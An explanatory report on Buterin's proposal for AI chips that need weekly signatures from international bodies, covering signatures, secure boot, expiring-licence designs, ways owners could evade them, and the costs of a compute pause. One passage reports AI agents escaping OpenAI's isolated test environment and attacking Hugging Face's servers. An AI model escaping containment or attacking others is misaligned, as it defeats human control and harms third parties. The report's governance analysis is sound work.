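# AI chips that need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running

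## The proposal and the background it needs

AI chips are processors built for training or running large AI models in data centres. In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a way to stop nearly all of them at once. Each new chip would need a signed authorization from three international bodies every week to keep running. If the bodies stopped signing, the chips would stop soon afterwards, wherever they were and whoever owned them.

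Buterin (2025) describes the design in one paragraph of a long essay, *d/acc*. It suggests that industrial-scale AI hardware could carry "a trusted hardware chip" that would let it keep running only if it received "3/3 signatures once a week from major international bodies". At least one of the three bodies must have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The signatures would be device-independent, meaning that they name no particular chip, so the same signatures would keep every chip running. Optionally, the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the bodies had published their signatures on a blockchain. Random inspections could check that the hardware contained the trusted chip.

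A permission like this, which expires after a short period unless someone renews it, is a heartbeat licence, and the organisations that renew it are the signing bodies. Engineers call a rule that requires signatures from at least k of n possible signers a k-of-n rule. Buterin's rule is 3-of-3. All three bodies must therefore sign for the chips to keep running, so any one of them can stop the chips by withholding its signature, though he does not spell this out.

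Buterin's proposal is a sketch that leaves most of the engineering questions open. He names no candidates for the three bodies and does not say where "industrial-scale" begins. His wording covers hardware as it "gets produced", which leaves out chips already in use. He also gives no grace period for a chip whose authorization has lapsed and no procedure for a body that loses its key.

### Where the idea stands in the essay

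The name d/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Its core claim is that people should speed up technologies that help with defence, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, without handing more power to central authorities. A worldwide off switch held by three institutions is an odd proposal for such an essay, and Buterin makes it in response to an objection. Critics in the AI safety community had told him that defensive technology would come too late if human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence came three years later. So he asks what regulation he would support in the least convenient world, where the risk is high and the timeline may be five years.

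Buterin's first answer is legal liability, which he prefers partly because of problems with the alternatives. California's SB-1047, the main AI bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained a near-leading model for about $6 million, and Buterin took this as a sign that lawmakers had fitted the rule too closely to the technology of the time. Liability doesn't depend on a cost threshold. He would place it on users first, then on the companies that deploy and develop models, and perhaps also on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks while doing serious damage, which would give them a reason to secure it. He concedes that liability leaves a gap for armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, because they are hard to sue.

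The hardware lock is his second choice, which he "would go for" if someone convinced him that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. It would provide a way, unused in normal times, to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Within this strategy, he begins with simpler measures that others had proposed, such as registering AI hardware and verifying its location, and then offers the weekly signatures as the "more advanced approach".

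He writes that both strategies "have holes in them" and are only "temporary stopgaps", because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The lock is meant to give more time for the defensive technologies discussed in the rest of the essay.

### The restatement of December 2025

Buterin returned to the subject on X on 17 December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building large AI data centres. Basu reports in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* that Sanders wanted to halt what he called an "unregulated sprint" and put AI under democratic control. According to *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*, Buterin was replying to another user's post about the plan, not to Sanders directly.

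The opening of Buterin's post lists arguments for and against a moratorium, so "pushes back" is a little strong. *Vitalik* (2026), by a blockchain editor who signs as energy001@Brenda, reproduces that opening. In favour of a moratorium, Buterin counted the slowdown itself as good and welcomed a debate that would separate very large clusters from consumer hardware. Against it, he thought it more useful to build towards a "pause button" for a cut of 90–99% lasting one to two years, at a more critical moment in the future. These were the same figures as in January. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) also gives both sides. One account wrongly said the cut would arrive "within a year or two", but in Buterin's own words that is how long it would last.

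None of these reports mentions weekly signatures or international bodies, so the exchange revived the aim but not the mechanism. A moratorium stops new construction now and leaves existing data centres running, whereas a standby pause lets construction continue and would later shut down most of what had been built if a reason arose. Bernie Sanders continued to pursue the moratorium, which his Senate office presented as a bill in March 2026 in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

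### Keys and signatures

Buterin's lock works only if the chip can tell a genuine authorization from a forged one. Cryptographers solved this problem in the 1970s with pairs of linked numbers. The owner of a pair keeps one number, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. The private key's holder can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

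A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest such systems, shows how this works. Suppose a signing body publishes the pair (33, 3) as its public key and keeps the number 7 private. To authorize week 2, it raises 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, then divides by 33 and uses the remainder, 29, as the signature. A chip that receives the message "2" and the signature "29" raises 29 to the 3rd power, which gives 24,389, then divides by 33 and finds the remainder 2. This matches the message, so the signature is valid. If someone presents the same signature as an authorization for week 3, the calculation still gives 2 instead of 3, so the check fails.

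The secret number in this example, 7, is easy to find, because anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work it out. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split such a number into its factors. Real systems also sign a hash of the message instead of the message itself. A hash is a short, fixed-length number computed from a piece of data, and changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash.

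In a system like Buterin's, each chip could hold three public keys and run three such checks a week. The chip needs no secret for this, so an attacker who takes one apart and reads the keys learns only what the signing bodies had already published, and still cannot sign anything. However, the hardware has to be secure enough to prevent an attacker from altering the keys or skipping the check.

### The optional extra: a public record and a proof about it

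A blockchain, for this purpose, is a public logbook that nobody can alter unnoticed. Many computers hold copies. Entries are grouped into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it. If someone later alters the signing bodies' authorization for week 10, the hash of that block changes and no longer matches the one recorded in the next block, so anyone with an unaltered copy can detect the change. A rule that signatures count only if they appear in such a log would make it hard for the bodies to secretly authorize a favoured user.

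It would be impractical for an AI chip to download a whole blockchain every week to look for three signatures, so the proposal uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The usual illustration has a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees colour always answers correctly, while someone guessing would get twenty rounds right only about once in a million tries. After enough rounds, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

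In modern versions, one party computes a proof, a small file that anyone can check quickly, with no back-and-forth. For the AI chip, the small size matters more than the secrecy, because a compact proof that "these signatures are in the log" could be used in place of the log.

### Firmware, secure boot and the trusted chip

Firmware is the low-level software that is stored on a device and controls its hardware. On a graphics card, for instance, it sets the fan speed and clock rate. An owner who could load any firmware onto the chip could therefore install a version without the weekly check.

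Secure boot is the standard defence against altered firmware. When the device powers up, a small, unchangeable program built into the silicon at the factory computes the hash of the stored firmware and checks the maker's signature on it. If an owner has altered even one byte, the hash differs, the signature no longer matches, and the device does not start. A chip with a design like Buterin's therefore checks the signature on the maker's firmware at start-up and the signatures on its authorization to run once a week.

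Parts of this are already ordinary commercial technology. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the iPhone, which uses on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized applications, and Google, which uses similar ones to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The report outlines a hardened "security module" on every high-performance AI chip that would stop the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. Buterin's "trusted hardware chip" would do much the same job. But the report warns that makers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, which the owner of an AI chip always has.

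### Why data-centre chips

The proposal exempts laptops and gaming cards but is still meant to remove 90–99% of available computing power. That can work only if most serious AI computing happens on specialised chips in data centres.

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites 10²⁵ operations as an initial ceiling used in regulatory proposals, and 10²⁰ operations per second as a comparable figure for the capacity of a cluster. A recent data-centre chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to reach the ceiling. A cluster with the cited capacity, equal to 100,000 such chips working at full speed, would need about 28 hours.

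Enough home computers could match a data centre's raw speed, but the chips in a training run also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and over household internet connections they would spend most of their time waiting. Data-centre chips have high-speed links for this, and much more memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes before any work begins. Holding it takes eleven data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or sixty-three gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Small models run on consumer hardware, and Buterin's five-year rule of thumb implies that today's large ones eventually will too.

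### Three meanings of "kill switch"

People use "kill switch" for mechanisms that fail in quite different ways.

One way to shut down a chip remotely is to send it a stop command. The owner of a stolen phone can lock it this way, but if the thief keeps the phone offline, the message never arrives. A stop command for chips has the same weakness, since anyone who wants to keep computing can cut the connection.

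A chip whose permission expires stops when the next signature fails to arrive, so no "off" command has to reach it. This is a dead-man's switch, like the pedal a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. If the driver collapses and the pedal comes up, the train brakes. Cutting the chip's connection only makes it stop sooner. However, an accidental network failure has the same effect as a deliberate pause, so engineers call the system fail-closed.

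The phrase can also mean cutting a building's electricity. This works on hardware of any age, without special chips or cryptography, but it requires someone with authority over each site. A data centre with its own generators may keep running for a while, and an owner can move the chips to another building. Cutting the power also shuts down other services on the same servers, such as hospital records.

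Under Buterin's proposal, an AI chip's permission to run expires unless several international bodies regularly sign to renew it. He uses the term "kill switches" only once, for something he wants to keep out of consumer laptops.

### Earlier and parallel work

The lapsing licence predates January 2025. A year earlier, Aarne, Fist and Withers described it in the CNAS report as a licence key for data-centre chips that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. They noted that some commercial hardware already worked this way. A related idea, offline licensing, would let a chip check its licence without a live connection to the issuer. Al Ramiah and colleagues include it in their "Compute Pause Button" of September 2025, a framework that combines hardware limits with chip tracking and export controls. They credit most of the framework's mechanisms to earlier work by Scher and Thiergart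 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The two reports' aims differ somewhat from Buterin's. Al Ramiah and colleagues aim to prevent training runs above a set size, leaving smaller work unaffected. The CNAS design allows for a "chip-specific operating license", which a regulator could refuse to one smuggler or one country without affecting anyone else. Buterin's proposal uses the same kind of expiring permission but doesn't tie it to a specific chip.

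## What a standby pause is meant to achieve

A standby pause would cut most of the world's industrial AI computing for a limited period in an emergency, whereas the moratorium that Sanders wants would stop new construction immediately. A permanent cap sets a lasting ceiling on the size of training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds four with a strict ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which the highest ceiling would have allowed but the lowest would not.

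A standby pause shuts down machines that are already running, whatever they are doing. A slowdown, by contrast, only lowers the rate of growth, for instance by limiting how many chips factories may make. The "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues is, despite its name, a temporary cap on training runs.

The case for a standby pause rests on five claims: that a warning will come in time, that computing power is what makes AI dangerous, that removing 90–99% of it is enough, that a pause of one or two years is worth having, and that a switch does developers little harm while it is unused. Buterin gives each claim a sentence or two.

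### Whether a warning would come

Buterin envisions a pause if there are signs that a nearly superintelligent AI is starting to do things that could end in catastrophe. AI systems sometimes misbehave visibly before they are capable of the worst harm. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a group of AI agents broke out of the company's isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This was a public warning of a sort, and OpenAI released Astra anyway. People may disagree about whether a particular warning is serious enough to justify a pause. The 3-of-3 rule helps because the chips stop if even one body is persuaded and withholds its signature.

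Al Ramiah and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the warning will come. They argue that the ways advanced AI could fail are poorly understood and perhaps unpredictable, and that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody has thought of. They therefore prefer a limit on computing power, which applies before anyone has seen a problem. A standby pause depends on a warning, so even a well-engineered switch is useless if the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself.

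### From the decision to the stop

A warning must arrive early enough for the chips to stop, and chips with a weekly licence can take up to a week to stop. Suppose the bodies sign every Monday at noon for the next seven days. If one of them decides on Monday afternoon to withhold its next signature, the chips run for almost another week. If it decides on Sunday night, they run for about twelve hours. A decision at a random moment takes effect after three and a half days on average.

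With weekly licences, a three-day grace period would lengthen the worst-case delay before a pause takes effect from seven days to ten. Signing ahead also lengthens the delay. If the bodies hand over the next week's signatures on Friday in case of breakdowns, then change their minds that evening, the chips can keep running until the Monday after next. The bodies cannot revoke those signatures, because a chip with a valid licence does not need to contact anyone.

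For a model still in training, a week's delay is usually tolerable because it is only about 8% of a three-month run. It matters only if the run is nearly finished. Even so, a lot of computing can be done in a week. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that the largest site of the time could complete that many runs in a month, or about five a week. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

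Because the signatures are renewed weekly, the lock suits emergencies that build up over weeks, such as alarming test results from a half-trained model, or evidence that AI systems are improving their successors faster than people can check the work. It is too slow to stop an AI that is already breaking into other computers. A model with a trillion parameters fills two terabytes and can be copied over a ten-gigabit-per-second link in under half an hour, so it could be copied many times in a week, including to hardware without the lock. Buterin suggests that a cut in computing power could decide "a fast-paced battle" between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it, but his weekly schedule is poorly suited to one. Someone would first have to cut the power or the network at the site, and the lapsing licence could then keep the AI from using most other data centres.

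Daily signatures would cut the wait to a day at most, but would leave less time to repair a fault in the signing system before the chips stopped by accident. The one advantage of the longer wait is that a hospital or a bank would have a few days to move its work elsewhere, though a developer could use the same days to copy a model to unlocked machines.

### Whether computing power is the right thing to cut

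Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold rise over fourteen years in the computing power behind the top models. Epoch AI puts the growth for leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. The companies that pay for this computing power evidently think it makes the models better, though these figures don't prove that it does. Buterin adds that a new approach depends most on computing power in its early versions, before anyone has made it efficient. If that is right, a cut in computing power would have the most effect when something new and dangerous had just appeared.

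The best counterexample is GPT-5. Each earlier model in the series was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern after the large GPT-4.5 disappointed. By then developers were also getting better results by letting models compute for longer while answering. Buterin cites this shift as an argument against rules based on training compute.

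That shift is a smaller problem for a hardware pause, because a stopped chip can neither train nor run a model. Large training runs also continued after the break in the pattern. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI described Astra as the product of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at one of its Stargate sites. A cut in computing would also affect the research behind a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that companies use much of their computing on experiments before the final run.

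### How much would keep running

Koopmanschap and Barten quote Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which is measured in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips by how many 8-bit operations they can perform per second, so one Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3. The count covers chips sold up to the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12–16 million were in operation by then. It also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025 and forecasts similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to about 60 million.

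| H100-equivalents | Before the cut | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In operation, end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 1.2–1.6 million | 120,000–160,000 |
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20.2 million | 2.0 million | 202,000 |
| Sold by end of 2026, if the stock triples again | about 60 million | about 6 million | about 600,000 |

Two million is still more than OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that figure at about 1.7 million, the highest estimate for any of the five leading labs. Two million is also nearly twice the projected capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists as the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026.

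OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each worth about two and a half H100s, or roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. Based on 2025 sales figures, a 90% cut would leave enough for eight such clusters, and a 99% cut would leave about four-fifths of one. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their top speed would perform 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. That is slightly more than the commenter's guess for training Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model in the spring of 2026.

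Even 1% of the world's AI computing could train a leading model of early 2026, if someone gathered it in one place. That would be hard, since the chips still running would belong to many owners in many countries. The two ends of Buterin's range are different policies, because a 99% cut would probably end frontier training for as long as it lasted, while a 90% cut might only make it scarcer.

He deliberately leaves a remainder, partly to avoid forcing small countries to take part. But he sets the cut as a percentage, so the remainder grows with the industry. On the projection for the end of 2026, 1% would be more than two Astra-sized clusters. The largest runs are growing too. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 chips online for Astra's successor.

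Locked chips would take years to reach 90% of the world's total, because only new chips would have the lock. If every chip sold after a certain date had it and older chips stayed in use, the total would have to grow tenfold before locked chips made up 90%, and a hundredfold before they made up 99%. At a growth rate of 2.5 to 3 times a year, reaching 90% would take two to two and a half years, and reaching 99% would take four to five. It would take less time if owners retired old chips and more if sales slumped.

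Some of the chips still running might also be in the wrong hands. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding it, but cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A hidden cluster of 100,000 is about half a percent of the 20.2 million, but it would be about half of everything still running after a 99% cut that spared it.

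Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them can hold a model with a trillion parameters, and 200,000 could hold 8,000 copies. If the danger comes from a model that already exists, even a 99% cut in running chips would only limit the number of copies, and the danger would remain.

### What would stop along with training

Most AI chips are not training frontier models. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading labs used less than half of the world's operating AI computing at the end of that year. The rest went to uses such as systems that choose posts and advertisements at Meta and Google, smaller developers' chatbots, and models for biology and robotics. A device-independent signature covers all these uses, so they all stop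 when it lapses. A limit on particular uses could spare the others, but it would need a way to grant exemptions, which Buterin wants to rule out.

The remaining two million H100-equivalents would be more than enough to run OpenAI's services as they stood at the end of 2025, which used about 870,000. But nobody could ration this computing power, because the chips still running would be the ones without a lock, and their owners would decide how to use them.

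These losses affect the first claim as well as the cost. The more disruption a pause would cause, the more certain a signing body will want to be before it acts, and the later it will act.

### What one or two years would buy

Buterin argues that one or two extra years would be valuable, because a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. (He writes that their value "should not be overstated", but plainly means "understated".) The time would go to the defensive technologies he favours, including ways to make people harder to manipulate. A government that had just seen a credible warning would presumably fund such work more readily than it does now.

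In the same essay, he also gives objections to slowing down. He thinks technology has been so good for people on balance that any delay does harm that is hard to overstate. He also warns that in a world without totalitarian control, whoever cheats most on a slowdown gets ahead. He says a slowdown can work for a while, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but not forever. Limiting the pause to one or two years partly answers these objections, but the hidden cluster with half the world's remaining computing shows how much a cheater could gain.

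Better algorithms would also shrink the gain, because they lower the computing power needed for dangerous abilities, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, developers would need only a ninth of the original computing power after two years. A 90% cut would then have lost nearly all its effect, while a 99% cut would still leave them about eleven times short. The pause would slow progress in algorithms, because researchers test many of their ideas on the same chips, but theory and small experiments on gaming cards would continue. Koopmanschap and Barten mention research bans as one way to slow it further, but they don't estimate how well bans would work.

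Buterin says that a supercomputer's work can be done on a laptop about five years later, which would limit how long the strategy can last. Five years looks too short for training. Fitting Astra's run onto a single H100 in that time would require hardware and algorithms together to improve twelvefold every year, and a laptop is much slower than an H100. Five years is more plausible for running a finished model, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level.

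Existing abilities spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models that anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. For hacking and other cyber abilities, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a gap of six to seven months in October. A pause that began a year after a dangerous ability first appeared would probably come too late to keep it out of downloadable models, which nobody can recall. Such a pause would do more to delay abilities that no model yet had.

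### The restart

Factories would keep making chips while a pause stopped the existing ones from running. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about two and a half times a year since 2024. If production kept to the pace of 2025, the stock would triple during a one-year pause and grow ninefold during a two-year one. With the supposed threefold yearly gain from algorithms as well, developers would restart with the equivalent of nine times their earlier computing capacity after one year and 81 times after two.

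Those numbers are upper limits, because owners whose chips earned nothing would cancel orders and chipmakers would cut production. But any chips that did build up would speed up progress after the pause, possibly beyond the pace it would have had without one, and so recover some of the postponed progress. Limits on chip production would reduce the build-up, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them. A gradual restart would also help, but Buterin's lock does not allow one, because the signatures that restart one chip restart all of them.

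### What an unused switch costs

Buterin expects that merely having the ability to pause the chips would do developers little harm. He is probably right about daily operation, since the chips would run at full speed on any task and need only a small file each week.

The cost would appear in the financing. Some owners use their data centres as collateral for loans, and lenders would have to consider that the equipment might earn nothing for a year or two. Suppose a pause destroyed $1 trillion in value and investors put its chance at 1% a year. The expected loss would be $10 billion a year, or about 1% of the nearly $1 trillion that Epoch AI expects to be spent on AI chips and data centres in 2026. That fits Buterin's description, but a 10% chance would raise the expected loss to $100 billion a year, too much to fit it. Neither figure includes the money that owners would lose if the chips stopped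 by mistake.

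## How a licence that expires can stop a chip

An AI chip with an expiring licence stops when the licence runs out. It needs no "off" command, so it stops even in a shielded room with no internet connection. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues (2025) consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device.

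Expiring licences also give owners a reason to make sure the messages get through, whereas owners would gain by blocking an "off" command. This works even for data centres that stay off the internet for security, because, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, a licence can arrive on physical media such as a memory stick.

Cutting a data centre's power is a cruder way to stop its chips, but it is easy to check. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), outsiders could probably confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw or thermal images. However, the authorities can cut power only at sites they know about, whereas a chip with an expiring licence would stop at a secret site too.

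### Licence, meter and throttle

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides any licensing mechanism into three parts. The licence states how much computing the chip may do, the meter counts how much it has done, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. A prepaid electricity meter works the same way. The customer buys credit, the meter counts it down, and a switch cuts the supply at zero.

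Chipmakers already sell something similar. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own.

A meter could count hours of running time, arithmetic operations, energy, or data moved to and from memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for most of these. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates them as the weakest kind of meter against an owner who wants to cheat.

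What the chip should count depends on the licence's purpose. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to limit the size of training runs, so they would allow each chip a set number of floating-point operations. For a simple on-off switch, counting clock cycles is enough. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step, so the count roughly measures how long the chip has been running.

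### A licence that firmware checks

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that might work. The licence is a small file that lists one chip's identity number, the licence's own number, and the number of clock cycles the licence allows. A regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre chip, they would last 6.8 days, almost the same as Buterin's week.

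When the chip powers up, secure boot first confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then does the following:

1. It looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and blocks all computing.
2. It compares the identity number in the licence with the chip's own, so that an owner cannot run a thousand chips on one licence.
3. It checks that the licence number is higher than any the chip has used before.
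4. It checks that the allowance is a sensible number (not a negative one, for example) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
5. It records the licence number as used and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
6. It subtracts cycles from the allowance while the chip works. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware returns to step 1.

Suppose the highest licence number a chip has used is 41. Licence 42 passes the third check, and the chip runs. If the owner presents the same file again a week later, the firmware rejects it because 42 is no longer higher than the highest number used. The owner cannot change the 42 to 43, because the signature would no longer match. The owner also cannot replace the regulator's public key with another and sign the licences themselves, because the key is part of the firmware and secure boot would detect the change.

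An owner could store several licences on the chip so that it moves from one to the next without interruption. More than one regulator could also sign each licence. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from all the regulators or from a fraction, such as two-thirds, mainly so that a thief with one stolen key could not forge licences. Requiring a fraction is a k-of-n rule, like the one behind Buterin's three signatures.

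The difficult part is keeping a record of which licences the chip has used. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory before using a licence and restore the copy afterwards, and the chip will then accept the licence again. Using an old but genuine authorization as if it were new is called a replay. To prevent this, Petrie prefers a counter made of electronic fuses, which a chip can blow but never repair. Chips already use such counters to stop owners from returning to older firmware, but may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses.

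If each licence uses up one fuse and a chip has 100 spare, weekly licences would run out in less than two years. To cover five years, each licence must last at least 18 days. Restarts make this worse, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current allowance. Saving the unused part would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't, which is harder to provide than a one-way counter.

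For chips without suitable memory, Petrie offers a variant in which the chip requests each licence. At start-up, the chip generates a message containing a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The owner forwards the message to the regulator, which signs it and sends it back. A signature on the number the chip has just generated must be new, so the chip does not need to remember old licences. The drawback is that information now has to travel out of the data centre as well as in.

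### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the firmware design, a single program decides whether the chip may run, so one successful attack on that program unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads the decision over thousands of small circuits in the silicon, called security blocks. Each block checks its own licence and controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs to work.

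One block might control a junction where data packets turn left if their address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. The junction works until the block's allowance runs out, and then packets stop getting through. Other blocks might control some of the chip's addition circuits. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working logic beside them, and repeat this for every chip.

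A block starts with an allowance of zero each time the chip powers up. It then generates a nonce. A small processor elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and passes them to the owner, who sends them to the authorizer. The authorizer signs each nonce, and the signatures return by the same route. If a signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It then subtracts one for every operation it lets through, and when the allowance reaches zero, it stops the logic it controls.

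The processor that carries the messages doesn't have to be secure. If someone tampers with it, it can at worst lose a nonce or deliver a false signature, and in both cases the block stays locked. The blocks hold no secrets, since each needs only the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuit.

The random numbers come from a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Electrical noise makes the timing of the flips slightly irregular, and the circuit turns this irregularity into random bits. One published version uses about 70 transistors.

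The signature checker takes up most of the block. A compact checker needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would use about 0.5% of its transistors. This estimate leaves out the circuits that carry messages between the blocks and the outside, but even a total several times larger would be a small part of the chip.

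### Whether an old licence could ever work again

An attacker could save every licence ever issued and wait for a block to repeat an old nonce. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different values. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1,825 days = 3.65 × 10¹² old licences

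Dividing this by the number of possible nonces gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁶ that a new nonce matches any earlier one. Petrie's footnote gives 36 × 10¹² licences and a chance of 10⁻²⁵. Both figures are ten times too high for 1,000 blocks per chip, though they would be right for the 10,000 blocks in the size estimate. The mistake makes no practical difference, because even at a billion new nonces a second, an attacker would wait about three billion years on average for a match.

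This calculation assumes that the nonces are truly random, which is hard to verify from outside. Petrie therefore suggests that some blocks instead form the nonce from their identity number and a count of the licences they have used. Each of these blocks records a licence by permanently setting one bit of memory, so daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits.

Other blocks could avoid public-key cryptography, in case someone finds a way to break it. In one version, the block and the authorizer share 10,000 secret random bits. The nonce determines 50 positions, and a valid licence must contain the right bits for those positions. Anyone who intercepts a licence learns up to 50 new bits, so after 100 licences an attacker might know half of them. To forge a licence, the attacker would then have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which could take 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or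 about a year if the block allows one attempt a second. Petrie would mix several kinds of block on the same chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not let an attacker unlock the rest.

### An allowance is not a deadline

Buterin's signatures would expire after a calendar week, whereas the allowances in both of Petrie's designs run down with use, so an owner can make one last by using it slowly. In the hardware design, a chip that is powered but idle keeps its allowance indefinitely. An owner who expected a pause could leave a cluster idle and use the saved allowance weeks after the bodies had stopped signing.

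The firmware design has a larger gap, because its licence files contain no date. An owner with ten unused files for each chip could run the chips for about ten weeks into a pause. Petrie proposes making owners prove that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones. The chip can supply the proof in a report signed with its own private key.

In the hardware design, an owner cannot store up licences this way, because each one is tied to a nonce that the block has already generated. The owner could still collect several in a row and build up a large allowance, so each block would need a limit on its allowance. With a limit of one week's work, a cluster could do at most one more week of computing after the last signature, though the owner could choose when. A fixed deadline would require a clock on the chip that the owner cannot set back.

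### What happens when the licence runs out

Petrie's firmware takes the chip from full speed to a complete halt. The hardware version could stop in stages, because each block counts only the operations that pass through it, so a busy block would use up its allowance before a less busy one. Once a few blocks have stopped, the chip's results may be wrong, and a user could waste hours on faulty calculations. The firmware could avoid this by halting the whole chip when the lowest allowance gets close to zero.

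A sudden halt destroys unsaved work. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, because hardware often fails. If a run on 100,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour, a halt at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or 50,000 chip-hours. That is small compared with a year without computing, but a late signature that stopped the chips for only minutes would lose just as much work.

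A gentler option is to slow the chip down. Ansari describes a 2024 proposal by the research institute RAND in which a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. The owner could still save files and run small jobs, but a training run that should take three months would take 25 years.

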